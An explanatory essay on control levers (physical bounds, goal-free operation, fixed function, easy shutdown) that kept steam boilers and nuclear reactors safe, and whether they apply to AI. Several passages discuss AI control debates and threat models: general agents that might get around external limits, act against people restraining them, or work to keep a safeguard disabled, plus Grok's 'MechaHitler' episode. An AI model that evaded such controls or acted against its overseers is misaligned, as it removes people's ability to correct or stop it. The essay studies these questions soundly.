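# Control levers that kept superhuman tools safe, and which of them carry over to AI

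## The four levers and the dispute over whether they carry over

A control lever is a feature of a machine, or of the place where it works, that lets people limit, correct or stop what the machine does. Examples include the brake on a lathe and the fence around a quarry crusher. Control levers are a large part of why people have been able to work for centuries beside machines that outdo them at some task, although people have also died when levers failed. The subject has become pressing again because companies now sell software that outdoes people at many tasks, learns its behaviour from data and can act without waiting for instructions. Engineers, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how many of the old levers still work on such software.

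### Exceeding people at one thing

Tower cranes, calculators and chess programs are each far better than people at one thing and worse than a small child at almost everything else. A tower crane lifts loads that no team of builders could lift, but it can do nothing else that a builder does. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman note that "computer" used to be a job title, that NASA employed people in that job until the 1960s, and that a ten-dollar calculator now does sums that no living person can. Chess programs beat every human champion.

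Hardly anyone feared the calculator, but AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, worries people more. Barak and Edelman offer some reasons. A person can't improve the play of a top chess program. Nobody fully understands how AlphaZero picks its moves, including its makers. And its training rewarded it for winning the game, so it will sacrifice a queen now to win much later. When Barak and Edelman wrote, this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, had achieved little outside games. Developers have since made it a standard part of building general AI models, as the physicist Aguirre (2025) describes in *Keep the Future Human*, so the last reason now applies to those models too.

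### The levers in everyday machines

A physical bound is a limit that matter, energy or location imposes regardless of what the machine's controls do. For example, a vacuum cleaner cannot move farther from the socket than its cable allows, even if a fault runs the motor at full power all night.

Many machines pursue no goal. A basic microwave oven set for two minutes runs for two minutes, whether the soup inside is frozen or already boiling. It has no goal of heating the soup, so if somebody opens the door, it does nothing to make up the lost time. People can interrupt a machine like this, or use it for something else, and it won't work against them.

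Fixed function means that a machine can do only the kind of task its makers built it for. A sewing machine may sew a crooked seam or injure a finger, but it only ever pushes a needle through whatever lies under the presser foot, so the manufacturer can list the ways it might hurt somebody and fit a guard.

Shutdown is easy when people can stop the machine quickly, the stop works, and stopping does little harm. When you release the button on a food processor, the blade halts within a second or two, leaving some onions half-chopped. A hospital ventilator may have an equally good switch, but stopping it can harm the patient who needs it to breathe.

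The food processor also has the other levers. It sits on a counter at the end of a cable, it has no goals, and it only chops. Most household machines combine the levers in this way, so a long record of safe use does not show which lever was responsible.

### Goals, learning and generality

A goal-directed system changes its actions as circumstances change so as to keep bringing about the same outcome. A thermostat does this in a small way by turning on the heating when the room cools. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, places the thermostat at one end of a spectrum. A thermostat that also works the windows is a little further along, and a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees is far along.

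Grace thinks the concept is vague, and the vagueness matters for control because we can know that a system has a goal without knowing how hard it will resist interference. A system can tend towards an outcome without taking every chance to secure it. A household robot that ran on a huge list of if-then reflexes might tidy reliably for years without ever looking for a new way to tidy. The time horizon also matters, since a player who cares only about the current timed chess game has no reason to use up the clock gathering resources for better chess.

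A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or reward, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A spam filter trained on old mail is a learned system. The training procedure adjusted a large set of numbers until the filter scored well at telling junk from legitimate mail, and because nobody wrote the resulting rule, nobody can look it up.

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is one learned system that can attempt most tasks done on a computer, including tasks nobody planned for. Aguirre distinguishes it from older software by separating a program's results from its scope and behaviour. No person could predict a strong chess program's moves, but everyone can predict that it will only play chess. With a general-purpose model, the scope is uncertain too. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text accurately, and it developed abilities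 that its trainers had neither intended nor foreseen.

A system can have some of these properties without the others, as the table shows. The last row is an AI agent, a model that uses tools in a loop, acting, seeing the result and acting again to work towards a task.

| System | Goal-directed | Learned | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | In a thin sense | No | No |
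| Spam filter trained on old mail | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaZero | Yes, within the game | Yes | No |
| Chat model answering one question | Only the user's goal, for one answer | Yes | Yes |
| AI agent at work on a long task | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Separating these properties is useful because they threaten different levers. A system that pursues a goal is no longer indifferent to outcomes, as a microwave oven is. If the system is also general, its manufacturer can't list all the injuries it might cause. Learning is a less direct threat because it removes the written rules that an engineer could have used to check for goals or possible injuries.

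### Where the question came from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, raised the problem in a lecture in December 1959. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), disputed what he saw as a common public belief that machines produce only what people put into them, and that people can therefore step in whenever they like. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed the record of past games and revised the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After ten to twenty hours of this, it played markedly better than the man who had programmed it, with tactics he had not foreseen.

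Wiener then argued that a stop switch is useful only if the operator knows when to press it. To know that, the operator has to understand what the machine is doing, which can take longer than the machine takes to finish. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his legs are. The operator of a very fast machine may likewise have a working switch and not know "until too late, when to turn it off". The machine does not have to be fast in the ordinary sense for this to happen. He imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsold stock, because the owner learns six months late that he should have halted production.

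Wiener also concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation of it". A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points even as the country was lost. He doubted that machines would stay obedient as they became more capable. Slaveholders, he wrote, wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but nobody can fully have both.

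Five years later the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition is circular, because people would rely on the machine for instructions on controlling it, and they could trust those instructions only if the machine was already docile.

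In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the options into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what a system can do, for instance by confining it, keeping it weak or fitting tripwires that halt it. Motivation selection shapes what the system wants. Physical bounds, fixed function and easy shutdown are all forms of capability control. Cranes and food processors have no goals to shape, so their engineers could use only capability control. Bostrom judged capability control to be a temporary and auxiliary measure for a system much smarter than the people controlling it.

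### The case for continuity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of the view that familiar methods are enough to control AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and they argue that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025 and controlling it to make up a growing part of people's jobs.

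In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long chain of events separates a more capable model from any effect on the world. Somebody has to build a product, an organisation has to adopt it, and the staff have to change how they work. Harm comes when people deploy a system, and people can intervene at each step. Many of the limits on a system's power therefore lie outside it, and improving its design cannot remove them. One example would be a bank's rule that two officers must approve a large payment. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that people can control AI without first making its aims match their own (alignment), and that this does not even seem "particularly hard".

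For control, they look to methods from older fields, such as the computer security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. Their idea of control does not require a person to approve every action, because they think that person would either approve actions without scrutiny or lose out to a less careful competitor.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan also use a historical example, pointing out that automated tools for finding security holes have been "superhuman" for years. One kind, the fuzzer, feeds a program odd inputs until something breaks. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers. Defenders used them routinely and had some advantage because they had fuller access to the systems under test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough,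 with fifteen-year-olds taking down leading shopping sites.

The fuzzer is a good example of a superhuman tool that people absorbed, but most of the control levers still apply to it. It has one function and no goals of its own, and it stops when somebody closes it. Its history supports the claim that superhuman ability alone need not be a disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that finds a vulnerability, decides what to do with it and keeps going.

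On physical bounds, the two men concede that AI has no equivalent to enriched uranium, which nuclear weapons need and which is hard to get. In their view, AI's core techniques are well known, and rivals can match the leading models within months. They see this as a reason to prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, over trying to keep the technology out of circulation.

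The position has moved a little since 2025. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace and still treat alignment as one defence among many. But they now write that adapting to advanced AI will require dramatic institutional change. They also plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, which the 2025 guide set aside as unlikely to matter. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform to keep working, so they do not hold that present safeguards suffice.

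### The case against

Aguirre reaches the opposite conclusion by considering three properties of AI systems: autonomy (acting with little oversight), generality, and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks people can manage a system that is brilliant but narrow, general but in need of constant supervision, or autonomous within a small domain. He fears a system that has all three properties at or above the level of top human experts. Such a system could work hundreds of times faster than a person, and Aguirre calls it inherently uncontrollable because nobody can control what they can neither understand nor predict. He wants governments to cap the computing power that goes into AI and steer developers towards tools that do not combine all three properties.

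A system can be unpredictable without being uncontrollable. Nobody can predict a chess program's moves, but anyone can switch it off. Aguirre's own distinction between scope and results repairs the argument. The chess program is safe because its scope is predictable, even though its results are not, whereas a general-purpose agent does not have a predictable scope. He must also show that the system would use its abilities against the people trying to restrain it, or at least without regard to them, and that those people would lose.

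Barak and Edelman dispute that people would lose to an AI with long-term plans. They say people would have AI assistants of their own, which do short tasks that somebody can check. They also argue that the world is too chaotic for very elaborate plans to work well, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in strategy. Part of their evidence is that, on Swedish army entrance tests, men who later ran large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, against 1.2 for doctors, though the executives earned about three times as much. This is suggestive about people, but the dispute concerns systems outside the human range.

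The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also disputes continuity. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, after which estimates of what AI cannot do would no longer be reliable. The reply is most persuasive about how the people in charge behave. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that hospitals and courts adopt new methods slowly because mistakes there are costly. The AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, largely without their institutions' involvement. It also cites Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" for hours after an untested update. The Grok episode supports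 both sides, since the operator took the chatbot down without hurting anyone but put it back soon afterwards, and millions of people went on consulting it.

On this evidence, I think the two camps disagree less about AI itself than about the limits around it. Both accept that capabilities will keep growing. Narayanan and Kapoor count on external limits because people and organisations maintain them. Their critics expect people to give up those limits for speed, or a capable enough system to get around them.

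### Safety as a property of the whole arrangement

The argument has moved away from the device, which would not surprise researchers in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems. Nancy Leveson, who did much to shape the field, treats safety as a property of the whole system of machine, operators, managers and regulators. Roel Dobbe has applied her lessons to AI, where they imply that no design choice inside a model can make it safe by itself. An analyst also has to consider the setting in which people use the model and the institutions that oversee it.

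Leveson's best-known investigation, with Clark Turner, was of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. An earlier model, the Therac-20, shared some of its software, including at least one of the flaws. On the Therac-20 that flaw only blew fuses, because independent hardware stopped the beam. The makers of the Therac-25 left out much of that hardware and relied on software instead.

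The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor in looking for safeguards outside the software, and their critics in warning that a good record does not transfer once somebody replaces a part. The hospitals had taken the older machine's record as evidence about its programs, when much of its safety came from its circuits. The same doubt applies to every machine that people have kept under control. The vacuum cleaner stays near the wall only until someone fits a battery, and the food processor's button protects the cook only while the cook can see the blade. Before anyone relies on such a lever for AI, they need to know what it depended on.

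## Steam boilers: a material limit and a valve that opens by itself

Steam engines gave people far more strength than muscle could, but their boilers could kill everyone nearby. A boiler's main control lever is the safety valve, which is simple enough to work out on paper. Boilers with valves still exploded throughout the nineteenth century, because the valve depended on cooperative crews, sound iron and knowledge that its makers did not yet have.

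### How a boiler bursts

A boiler is a closed iron vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Steam takes up far more room than the water it came from, so the pressure climbs whenever the fire makes steam faster than the engine uses it. A Mississippi steamboat boiler of the 1850s could be 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick, and hold steam at 110 pounds per square inch. On every inch of its length, the steam pushes the two halves of the shell apart with a force of 42 × 110, or 4,620 pounds. The walls on the two sides resist that force with a combined cross-section of half a square inch, so each square inch of iron carries 9,240 pounds. That load doubles if the pressure doubles or if rust eats away half the wall's thickness.

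When a boiler's shell tears, most of the explosive force comes from the water, and a steamboat boiler held hundreds of gallons of it. Pressure keeps the water liquid well above its ordinary boiling point, so when the pressure drops, part of it turns to steam almost instantly. According to Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, a cubic foot of boiler water at 60 to 70 pounds of pressure holds as much energy as a pound of gunpowder.

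A boiler can also fail at its normal pressure. Steamboat boilers had flues, wide tubes that carried hot gas from the fire through the water. The surrounding water keeps a flue cool enough to stay strong, but if the water level falls and uncovers it, the iron can glow red, soften and collapse. On a typical steamboat only about an inch of water covered the flues, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that the pumps feeding the boiler ran off the main engine, so they stopped whenever the boat tied up, while the crew kept the fire going to save time. The great majority of explosions happened at or near a dock.

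### The valve and the plug

A safety valve is a lid over a hole in the boiler, held down by a weight. Steam pushes up on the lid with a force equal to the pressure times the area of the hole. A hole 3 inches across has an area of π × 1.5², or about 7.07 square inches, so steam at 100 pounds per square inch pushes up with about 707 pounds. If the lid and weight total 707 pounds, the valve stays shut below 100 pounds per square inch and lifts above it. Steam then escapes until the pressure falls and the lid drops back.

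Builders could avoid such a heavy weight by using a lever. If the lid sits 3 inches from the hinge and the weight hangs 30 inches from it, 71 pounds is enough. The lever also makes the valve easy to tamper with. Hanging another 20 pounds at the far end adds 200 pounds of force on the lid, which raises the limit from 100 to about 128 pounds per square inch.

The valve is a passive safeguard, which means it works without a person, a signal or outside power. It still has to be large enough to release steam as fast as the fire makes it. Scientific American's *Safety Plates for Steam Boilers* warned that an ordinary valve could be too small for a sudden burst of steam, and advised owners never to run a boiler above a third of the pressure it could stand.

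A safety valve does not protect against low water, because the pressure may be normal when the iron softens. Engineers had a second passive safeguard for that danger, the fusible plug, which the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick invented in 1803, according to Farm Collector. The plug has a core of tin or another metal that melts easily, and it screws into the boiler where the fire is hottest. The core stays solid while water covers the plug. If the water drops too far, the core melts and steam blows out through the hole, which warns the crew and relieves the pressure.

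### Why boilers kept exploding

James Watt thought high-pressure steam too dangerous, and his own engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds of pressure. After his patent expired in 1800, rivals soon introduced high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run. Nancy Leveson recounts this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). She cites a count by the US Commissioner of Patents of 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The number of deaths is uncertain. Bernhardt gives a later recount of 2,221, while Langlois and colleagues cite an estimate of 3,270.

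Crews habitually disabled their safety valves. In 1830 a journal described a captain who saw another boat overtaking his, jumped onto the valve and swore he would "beat her, or else blow up". Crews also had a more serious reason, since a boat that lacked power in a swift current could hit the rocks or another boat. Bernhardt notes that such accidents drowned many more passengers than explosions killed. Engineers wanted to be able to raise extra steam at once and resented any device that stopped them.

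The boilers were often of poor quality because owners were short of money and some suppliers stamped bad iron as good. Many had walls so thin that people could see them swell and shrink as the engine's valves opened and closed.

The makers also didn't know why boilers burst. Some blamed electricity, and others blamed hydrogen, which they thought formed inside the boiler. According to a popular theory, water flashed into steam when it struck red-hot iron, suddenly raising the pressure. An engineer who believed that only sudden rises were dangerous had little reason to worry when the gauge showed pressure rising slowly.

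### Experiments, laws and a code

In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, began testing these theories. The US Treasury paid for the experiments, in what historians regard as the first federal research grant. As Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts, the researchers built a small glass boiler and a larger iron one. When they added water to an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, which contradicted the popular theory. They also fed steam gradually into a boiler in an abandoned quarry until it burst, which showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a quick one. They found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of a fusible alloy, leaving a mixture that no longer melted at the intended temperature. Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the work, proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube that let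 in the heat but kept out the pressure.

The Institute reported on explosions in 1836 and recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Congress did nothing until the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people. That July it passed the first federal safety regulation, *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers. The act required a boiler inspection every six months but did not say what the inspector should test. Inspectors had little reason to be strict, because their only income from the work was the five dollars the owner paid them for each visit. The act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

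In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much stronger law. Once a year, inspectors now paid by the government had to fill each passenger steamer's boilers with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. A new boiler of the size worked out above could run at 110 pounds after passing a test at 165. Water barely compresses, so a boiler that fails this test leaks or splits instead of exploding. The law also required fusible alloys, licensed engineers, and a water supply that kept the flues covered even when the boat was stopped. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. Anyone who deliberately loaded or blocked a valve faced a $200 penalty and up to eighteen months in prison.

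The law exempted ferries, tugs, towboats and steamers under 150 tons, as Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* pointed out. Even on the boats it covered, inspectors were satisfied if they could hold the pressure to 170 pounds, according to Bernhardt, and crews usually ran at 175 to 200. Those pressures were higher than the ones used to test the boilers. The Treasury also promoted the Evans safety guard, which used a fusible alloy to warn of overheating. Hundreds of boats had one by 1855, but engineers called it "humbug" and complained that it took away their control over their own machinery. By the early 1860s the inspectors had quietly dropped it.

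Deaths nevertheless fell. Langlois and colleagues give yearly traffic and accident rates for the western rivers, where most explosions happened. Multiplying the two gives totals for the eight years on either side of 1 January 1853, when the U.S. Congress's new inspections took effect there.

| Western rivers | 1845–52 | 1853–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 103 | 47 |
| Deaths | 1,191 | 578 |
| Person-miles travelled (billions) | 12.0 | 20.8 |
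| Deaths per billion person-miles | 99 | 28 |

The death rate fell by almost three-quarters. Each explosion still killed about twelve people on average, so the whole improvement came from boilers exploding less often.

The 1852 law deserves only part of the credit. Explosions per mile had already fallen about tenfold between 1825 and 1852 as builders and crews improved their methods. Shortly before the law, many boats also acquired "doctor" pumps, which kept feeding the boiler while the boat was docked. Langlois and colleagues found that an earlier law, passed in 1838, had no measurable effect, but that explosions dropped well below the earlier trend after 1852. Their projection of that trend implies about 131 explosions in 1853–60, but only 47 occurred. On these figures, the trend explains roughly a third of the fall in the explosion rate between the periods before and after 1852. The law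 and anything else that changed at about the same time explain the rest.

Bernhardt is more sceptical, and cites a 1993 thesis by David Denault as evidence that inspection had no demonstrable effect on the rate of deaths and injuries. But Denault also co-wrote the 1994 paper, which found an effect on both explosions and deaths. The later analysis deserves more weight. Both works suggest that federal research on boilers may have saved more lives than the inspectors did.

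Congress had regulated only steamboats. By 1890 the United States had some 100,000 boilers, and many users had raised the pressure to get more work out of them. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts more than 2,000 explosions in the decade after the society was founded in 1880. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States but only 14 in Britain, where the authorities had begun enforcing high standards in the late 19th century. These figures are not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country.

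One of the American explosions that year levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. ASME conceived a common boiler code in 1911, and the first edition, dated 1914, came out in 1915 with 114 pages of rules. Manufacturers also stood to gain, because they had been stocking different materials to meet each state's specifications. Most states eventually adopted the code as law.

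By then the fusible plug had shown another weakness. After a boiler exploded on the steamship *Jefferson* in 1914, the US Bureau of Standards examined plugs from ships and found that traces of lead or zinc could make the tin core oxidise. Farm Collector reports that this could raise the melting point above 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit in as little as four months. In 1930 the Bureau concluded that a tenth of the plugs in service were unreliable. Plugs are harder to check than safety valves, which a crew can test by lifting, because the only sure test of a plug is to melt it.

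### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wrote her paper to warn software engineers. Her most relevant point for control levers is about safety devices that people install before they understand the failure. Boiler valves and plugs worked less well than their makers hoped because nobody knew what happened inside a boiler. Her software example is N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the computer uses the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where identical parts seldom break at random at the same moment. But software fails because of design mistakes, and experiments have cast doubt on the assumption that separate teams make independent mistakes.

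She also sees a parallel in how organisations behave. Boiler owners profited from overriding safety devices, while designers assumed operators would be careful and escaped most of the blame when operators were careless. At one airline, maintenance got worse after staff began deferring to an advisory program, and recovered when the program gave information only on request. In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents with that machine, Leveson found that engineers were still replacing hardware backups with software.

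Boilers are an imperfect comparison for software. A steamboat explosion killed about a dozen people on average, and engineers learned from the wreckage. Leveson thought computers would control systems in which even a few accidents could be disastrous, which leaves much less room for trial and error. Software also has an advantage over iron, because it is partly mathematical and engineers can prove things about a small enough program. Leveson praises a Canadian reactor's shutdown program, about 6,000 lines long, for being simple enough to check this way. A British one, at 100,000 lines, was beyond the methods of the time.

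Leveson prefers removing a hazard to guarding against it, which makes the safety valve a second-best solution. Low-pressure steam removed much of the danger, whereas the safety of a high-pressure boiler depends on its valve and its iron. But Watt's campaign against high-pressure steam only delayed its use, and Leveson thinks building simple, safe designs is more practical than opposing a useful technology.

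### What the valve depended on

The valve worked because one measurable quantity, pressure, tracked most of the danger and also supplied the force that opened the valve. Pressure did not track the danger of low water, which needed a separate device. Some nuclear reactors have a similar feature, in that rising heat slows the reaction. People who want to cap the computing power used for AI are looking for a quantity that could do what pressure did in boilers.

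Setting the valve correctly required knowing the pressure at which the boiler would burst. A valve set to open at 100 pounds is useless on a boiler that rust has weakened until it bursts at 90. The yearly test provided this information, but only for the boiler's condition on the day of the test.

A boiler also does nothing to hold its own valve shut. Rust or dirt may make the valve stick, but an inspector can find them, and they do not adapt to the inspection. All the deliberate interference came from people, and Congress could counter it with a locked case and the threat of prison. Neither measure would help much against a machine that performed better with the valve closed and could look for ways to keep it closed.

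## Nuclear reactors: stopping the reaction and removing the heat that remains

Nuclear power stations also boil water to drive an engine, but they heat it with a chain reaction, which can speed up far more abruptly than a coal fire. Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons, and in an emergency they insert all the rods at once. In most designs the reaction also slows as the fuel gets hotter. But at Chernobyl in 1986 the emergency stop probably made a power surge worse, and at Fukushima in 2011 three reactor cores melted even though the stop worked.

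### Why people can steer a chain reaction

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, giving off heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these leak out of the reactor or are absorbed by other materials, and the rest split more nuclei. If every generation of neutrons is as large as the one before, the power stays constant. Engineers call this state critical, and it is normal for a running reactor. Reactivity (ρ) measures how far the reactor is from that balance. At ρ = 0.001, each generation is about 0.1% larger than the last.

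Nobody could control a reactor with even that small excess if every neutron appeared at the moment of splitting. A generation would last about 0.0001 seconds, so power would grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.0001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.1 seconds. After one second, power would be 22,000 times higher.

About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission are delayed, because some fragments of the split nucleus release a neutron only when they decay. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives their average delay as 12.5 seconds. In its worked example, a generation of prompt neutrons (those that appear at once) takes 0.00005 seconds. Including the delayed ones raises the average generation time to 0.0813 seconds, about 1,600 times as long.

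The growth of power has to wait for these delayed neutrons as long as ρ is smaller than β, the delayed share, which is 0.0065. After a quick initial jump, the time that power takes to grow by a factor of e is

T = (β − ρ) / (λρ)

where λ is the rate at which the fragments decay, about 0.08 per second. For ρ = 0.001, this gives 0.0055 ÷ 0.00008, or about 70 seconds. Power jumps by some 18% at first and then rises by only about 1.5% per second. The handbook's companion volume, DOE's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), suggests a λ of 0.1 when power is rising, which shortens the period to 55 seconds. On either figure, an operator has time to read a dial and move a rod.

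That time disappears as ρ approaches β. Once ρ equals β, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones, and engineers call the reactor prompt critical. They call a reactivity of β one dollar, so the reactor in the example has about 15 cents. According to DOE, power in a prompt critical reactor could rise by several thousand per cent in less than a second. The margin shrinks as uranium fuel ages, because plutonium-239 builds up and gives off only about a third as many delayed neutrons as uranium-235. Over the life of a core, β can fall from 0.0070 to 0.0055.

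### A reactor that slows as it heats

In a reactor with negative temperature feedback, heating the fuel lowers the reactivity. The clearest example is the TRIGA, a small research reactor that the American company General Atomics developed in the 1950s. About 60 were built worldwide.

TRIGA fuel is an alloy of uranium and zirconium hydride. The hydrogen slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 most readily. In hot fuel the hydrogen atoms vibrate more, so a slow neutron that hits one may speed up instead of slowing down. The faster neutron travels farther before anything absorbs it, so it is more likely to escape from the fuel and end up in the surrounding water or steel. Heat also makes uranium-238, about 80% of the uranium in standard TRIGA fuel, capture more neutrons without splitting.

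*TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, a training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency, estimates that each degree Celsius of heating removes about 0.0001 of reactivity, so ten degrees would cancel the ρ = 0.001 in the earlier example. The effect is immediate because the uranium and most of the hydrogen responsible for it are in the same piece of metal. In a reactor that relies on water alone to slow its neutrons, heat must first pass from the fuel into the water.

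TRIGA operators can therefore deliberately take the reactor past prompt critical in a fraction of a second, which would wreck many other reactors. They do this by shooting a control rod out of the core with compressed air. In one pulse in January 2003, operators added two dollars of reactivity and the power peaked at 523 megawatts, more than 2,000 times what a typical small TRIGA produces when running steadily. The power stayed above half its peak for about 22 milliseconds, and the fuel temperature peaked at 259°C.

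A simple model explains most of this. Delayed neutrons arrive too late to affect the pulse, so only the reactivity above one dollar matters, which here is about 0.00696. With a generation time of 0.000043 seconds, power should grow by a factor of e every 6.2 milliseconds, and the instruments recorded 6.4. Each 1°C of warming removes about 0.0001 of reactivity, so the power should peak when the fuel has warmed by an average of about 70°C, which cancels the excess. The fuel keeps warming to about twice that rise while the power collapses. The control system inserts the rods a few seconds later, only to cut off the weak tail of the pulse.

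This feedback is a physical bound because it comes from the alloy. Its protection is limited, though, since a larger insertion of reactivity heats the fuel more before the power falls. Simnad, Foushee and West (1976), in *Fuel Elements for Pulsed TRIGA® Research Reactors*, explain that the designers wanted the surge to end before any damage even if all the available excess reactivity went in at once. Safety therefore depends as much on the amount of excess reactivity available as on the feedback, and a reactor's licence may limit that amount to about two dollars (a unit of reactivity).

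Tests in Idaho on a different research reactor fuel, thin plates of aluminium and uranium, show how much the TRIGA alloy contributes. About $2.40 of reactivity damaged the plates, and $3.60 violently destroyed the core. TRIGA fuel has withstood repeated pulses of $4.00. Boiling can also limit the power of water-cooled reactors, but Stone, Sleeper and colleagues (1959), in *Transient Behavior of TRIGA, a Zirconium-Hydride, Water-Moderated Reactor*, found that the heating of the fuel is the main limit in the TRIGA.

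### The emergency stop

Negative feedback limits the power without shutting the reactor down. To stop the reaction, operators insert rods containing boron, cadmium, hafnium or another strong neutron absorber. Engineers call rapid insertion of the safety rods a scram.

In many reactors, electromagnets hold these rods above the core. If the power fails or somebody cuts the cable, the magnets release them and they fall. In boiling water reactors like those at Fukushima, the rods enter from below, so water stored under pressure drives them upwards when the electrical signal stops. Both designs are fail-safe, meaning that a failure of the device leaves the machine in a safe state. Like a boiler's safety valve, the rods need no outside power in an emergency. But a loose wire can also shut down a healthy power station, which costs the owner money and gives the staff a reason to bypass the automatic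 shutdown.

A scram does not end the reaction instantly, because some fission fragments keep releasing neutrons as they decay. The slowest group of these fragments takes almost a minute to fall by half. A control rod has the most effect in the middle of the core, where neutrons are densest, and very little near the edge, so a rod that operators have pulled all the way out must travel some distance before it absorbs much.

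### Chernobyl: a stop that added reactivity

Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a type of reactor that uses graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry off heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, the steam absorbs fewer, so reactivity can rise. In normal operation, other effects outweighed this one and the overall feedback was negative.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) notes that the design documents described the steam effect as negative. Calculations after the accident showed that it was strongly positive once the fuel had been in use for a while. Losing all the water would then add four to five dollars of reactivity.

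On the night of 25 April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl were preparing to test whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps while it spun down. The reactor had run at half power for many hours, and its power then dropped to 30 megawatts for reasons that investigators never settled. At low power, xenon-135, a reaction product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the core. The operators withdrew almost all the control rods to compensate. They reached only 200 megawatts but went ahead with the test, although the plan called for 700.

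Withdrawing the rods strengthened the steam effect so much that the overall feedback became positive. It also made the emergency stop dangerous. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. It kept water out of the channel when the rod was up, which made the rod more effective in ordinary use. When the rod was fully withdrawn, this graphite sat in the middle of the core above 1.25 metres of water. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, reactivity rose at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

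When the test began, the pumps powered by the turbine slowed and more of the water turned to steam. The operators scrammed the reactor shortly afterwards, and the power surged and destroyed it. IAEA experts concluded that the scram was "probably a decisive contributory factor", but that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. A failing pump or a broken fuel channel could have started a similar one. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, two workers died that night, 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks, and at least 5% of the core escaped.

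INSAG-7 corrected a 1986 account in which Soviet experts blamed the operators for almost everything. Staff could easily bypass the plant's protections by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals, which cancelled automatic trips. On the night of the accident, they had shut off the emergency cooling system and blocked a trip that would have scrammed the reactor when the turbines stopped. But the chief engineer had approved shutting off the cooling system, and normal procedures required blocking the trip at low power. The IAEA experts thought that neither action had caused the accident. The blocked trip would have inserted the same faulty rods, so it might only have destroyed the reactor sooner.

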